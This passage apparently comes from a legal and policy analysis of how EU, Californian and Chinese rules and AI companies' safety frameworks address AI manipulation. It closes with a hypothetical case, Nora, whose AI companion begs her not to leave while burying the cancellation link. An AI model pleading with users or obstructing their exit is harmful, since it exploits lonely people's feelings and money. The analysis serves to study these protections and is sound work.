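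The directive provides some of that protection. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. If a decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

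The directive comes closer than most laws to providing a remedy for each part of the harm. But it does not itself set a minimum rate of pay, so a self-employed driver whose pay has fallen may understand the algorithm better and still earn too little.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to close gaps in consumer law. Its public consultation in 2025 covered deceptive interfaces, addictive design, personalised advertising that exploits weaknesses, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, so companies have no duties under the Act yet.

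If the Act defines addictive design clearly, a regulator could forbid particular features without proving that they had seriously harmed someone. That would remove the main obstacle in Article 5(1)(a), at least for consumers. Lawmakers will probably find it harder to decide whether to ban a feature outright or let users turn it off, since a setting gives no real choice to users who never find it.

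### Rules for AI companions in California and China

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might mistake a chatbot for a human, its operator must say clearly that it isn't one. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

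These rules mostly cover information and physical safety. A reminder may help a teenager who has lost track of time, but it does much less for an adult who knows that her AI companion is software and still feels guilty about leaving it. The law also doesn't forbid the companion from pleading with her to stay.

The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required companion services to offer a convenient way out and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to leave. When a user asked to leave, by pressing a button or saying so in the chat, the service had to stop promptly. The draft also prohibited emotional traps that lead people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

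A duty to stop when asked is easy to test. An inspector could say goodbye to an app a hundred times and count the replies that try to keep the conversation going, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, without having to show that the replies distorted anyone's motives. The duty would also rule out one more friendly question that some people might welcome, but they can always start a new conversation.

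### What AI companies promise

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that their developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

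The code's definition of manipulation covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. An AI companion that discourages one lonely user from ending a conversation would not obviously qualify, though millions of such conversations might. Developers must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but lost opportunities are not among the four risks they must always examine.

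Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so that misuse could cause harm on a severe scale. Akbulut and colleagues developed their experiments from the company's tests for this risk. A model could persuade most participants to switch investment funds, as the one they tested did, and still fall far short of this threshold.

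OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk when it removed the category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Later that year, it added emotional reliance, which concerns individual users more directly, to its standard safety tests for new models.

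Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research or commit sabotage. The company deals with manipulation mainly in a document it calls Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also wants Claude to tell users when it can't help, even if it can't say why, which protects their options in a small way because they can then look for help elsewhere.

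None of these three frameworks was designed to prevent wrongful refusals of loans or jobs, but the companies' usage policies for customers do cover them. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that could seriously damage people's rights. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions in fields such as insurance and finance.

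These rules are useful, but they do very little for a rejected applicant. She may not know which company's model the employer used, and the policies give her no right to appeal. To enforce them, the AI developer would have to discover the violation and cut off a paying customer. The policies also don't cover lenders that use their own scoring programs.

One could defend this arrangement by saying that the bank, rather than the general-purpose model it uses, refuses someone a loan and should be responsible. Prunkl similarly argues that harms to agency come mostly from how people use a system. The argument is weaker when thousands of employers use the same model to sort applications. If the model undervalues a certain kind of candidate, each employer sees only its own shortlist, while the developer could test for the bias once and correct it for everybody.

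Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The sample left out several leading developers that were not listed on a stock exchange at the time. Acknowledging a risk in an annual report does not commit a company to any action, whereas a safety framework can at least delay a model's release.

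### A companion app that obstructs leaving

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. Nora is a lonely 34-year-old in Ireland who pays €12 a month for an AI companion. When she tells it that she wants to cancel, it begs her not to abandon it. The cancellation link is at the bottom of the fourth settings screen, and she will lose €30 in virtual coins if she leaves. She gives up twice and pays for five months longer than she wanted, a total of €60.

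The table shows how each rule applies to the two obstacles. It includes the California and Chinese rules for comparison, although they would not protect a user in Ireland.

| Rule | The companion's pleading | The hidden cancellation link |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Covered only if significant harm is likely | Probably not covered |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not covered, since loneliness doesn't count | Not covered |
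| EU consumer law | Probably covered, as undue influence | Covered, as an unreasonable barrier |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's draft rules | Covered | Covered |
| Usage policy of the company that supplies the model | Possibly covered, as manipulation | Probably not covered |

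The AI Act would be more useful to Nora if her case were more serious. The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behaviour that could lead to suicide, so the ban may apply. The other is designed to be appealing but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so it is lawful. Nora's app falls between the two. If she were 15, her age would also bring her under Article 5(1)(b), but an authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

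Consumer law fits Nora's case best. The Commission's guidance on that law treats a decision to continue using a service as a commercial decision, so an authority could act against the pleading as well as the hidden link. Since June 2026, EU businesses have also had to provide an online function for withdrawing from contracts made on their websites or apps. This doesn't help Nora, because it covers only the withdrawal period after signing up, usually 14 days, and she has been a customer for much longer.

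One law covers both of Nora's problems, but an authority would need to issue a separate order for each. Requiring a visible cancellation button would not stop the AI companion from begging, and Nora would still have to search the settings for a way to cancel if the authority banned only the begging.

The €30 in coins is a further constraint. Neither a visible button nor a polite goodbye would return it, so Nora would also need a refund or a rule that unused credit can't expire. She could also claim back the €60 in fees, but few people would go to court over such sums. EU law allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of a group. If 50,000 customers had each paid €60 more than they wanted to, the claim would be worth €3 million, and the organisation would have a reason to demand the company's records of how it designed the goodbye messages.
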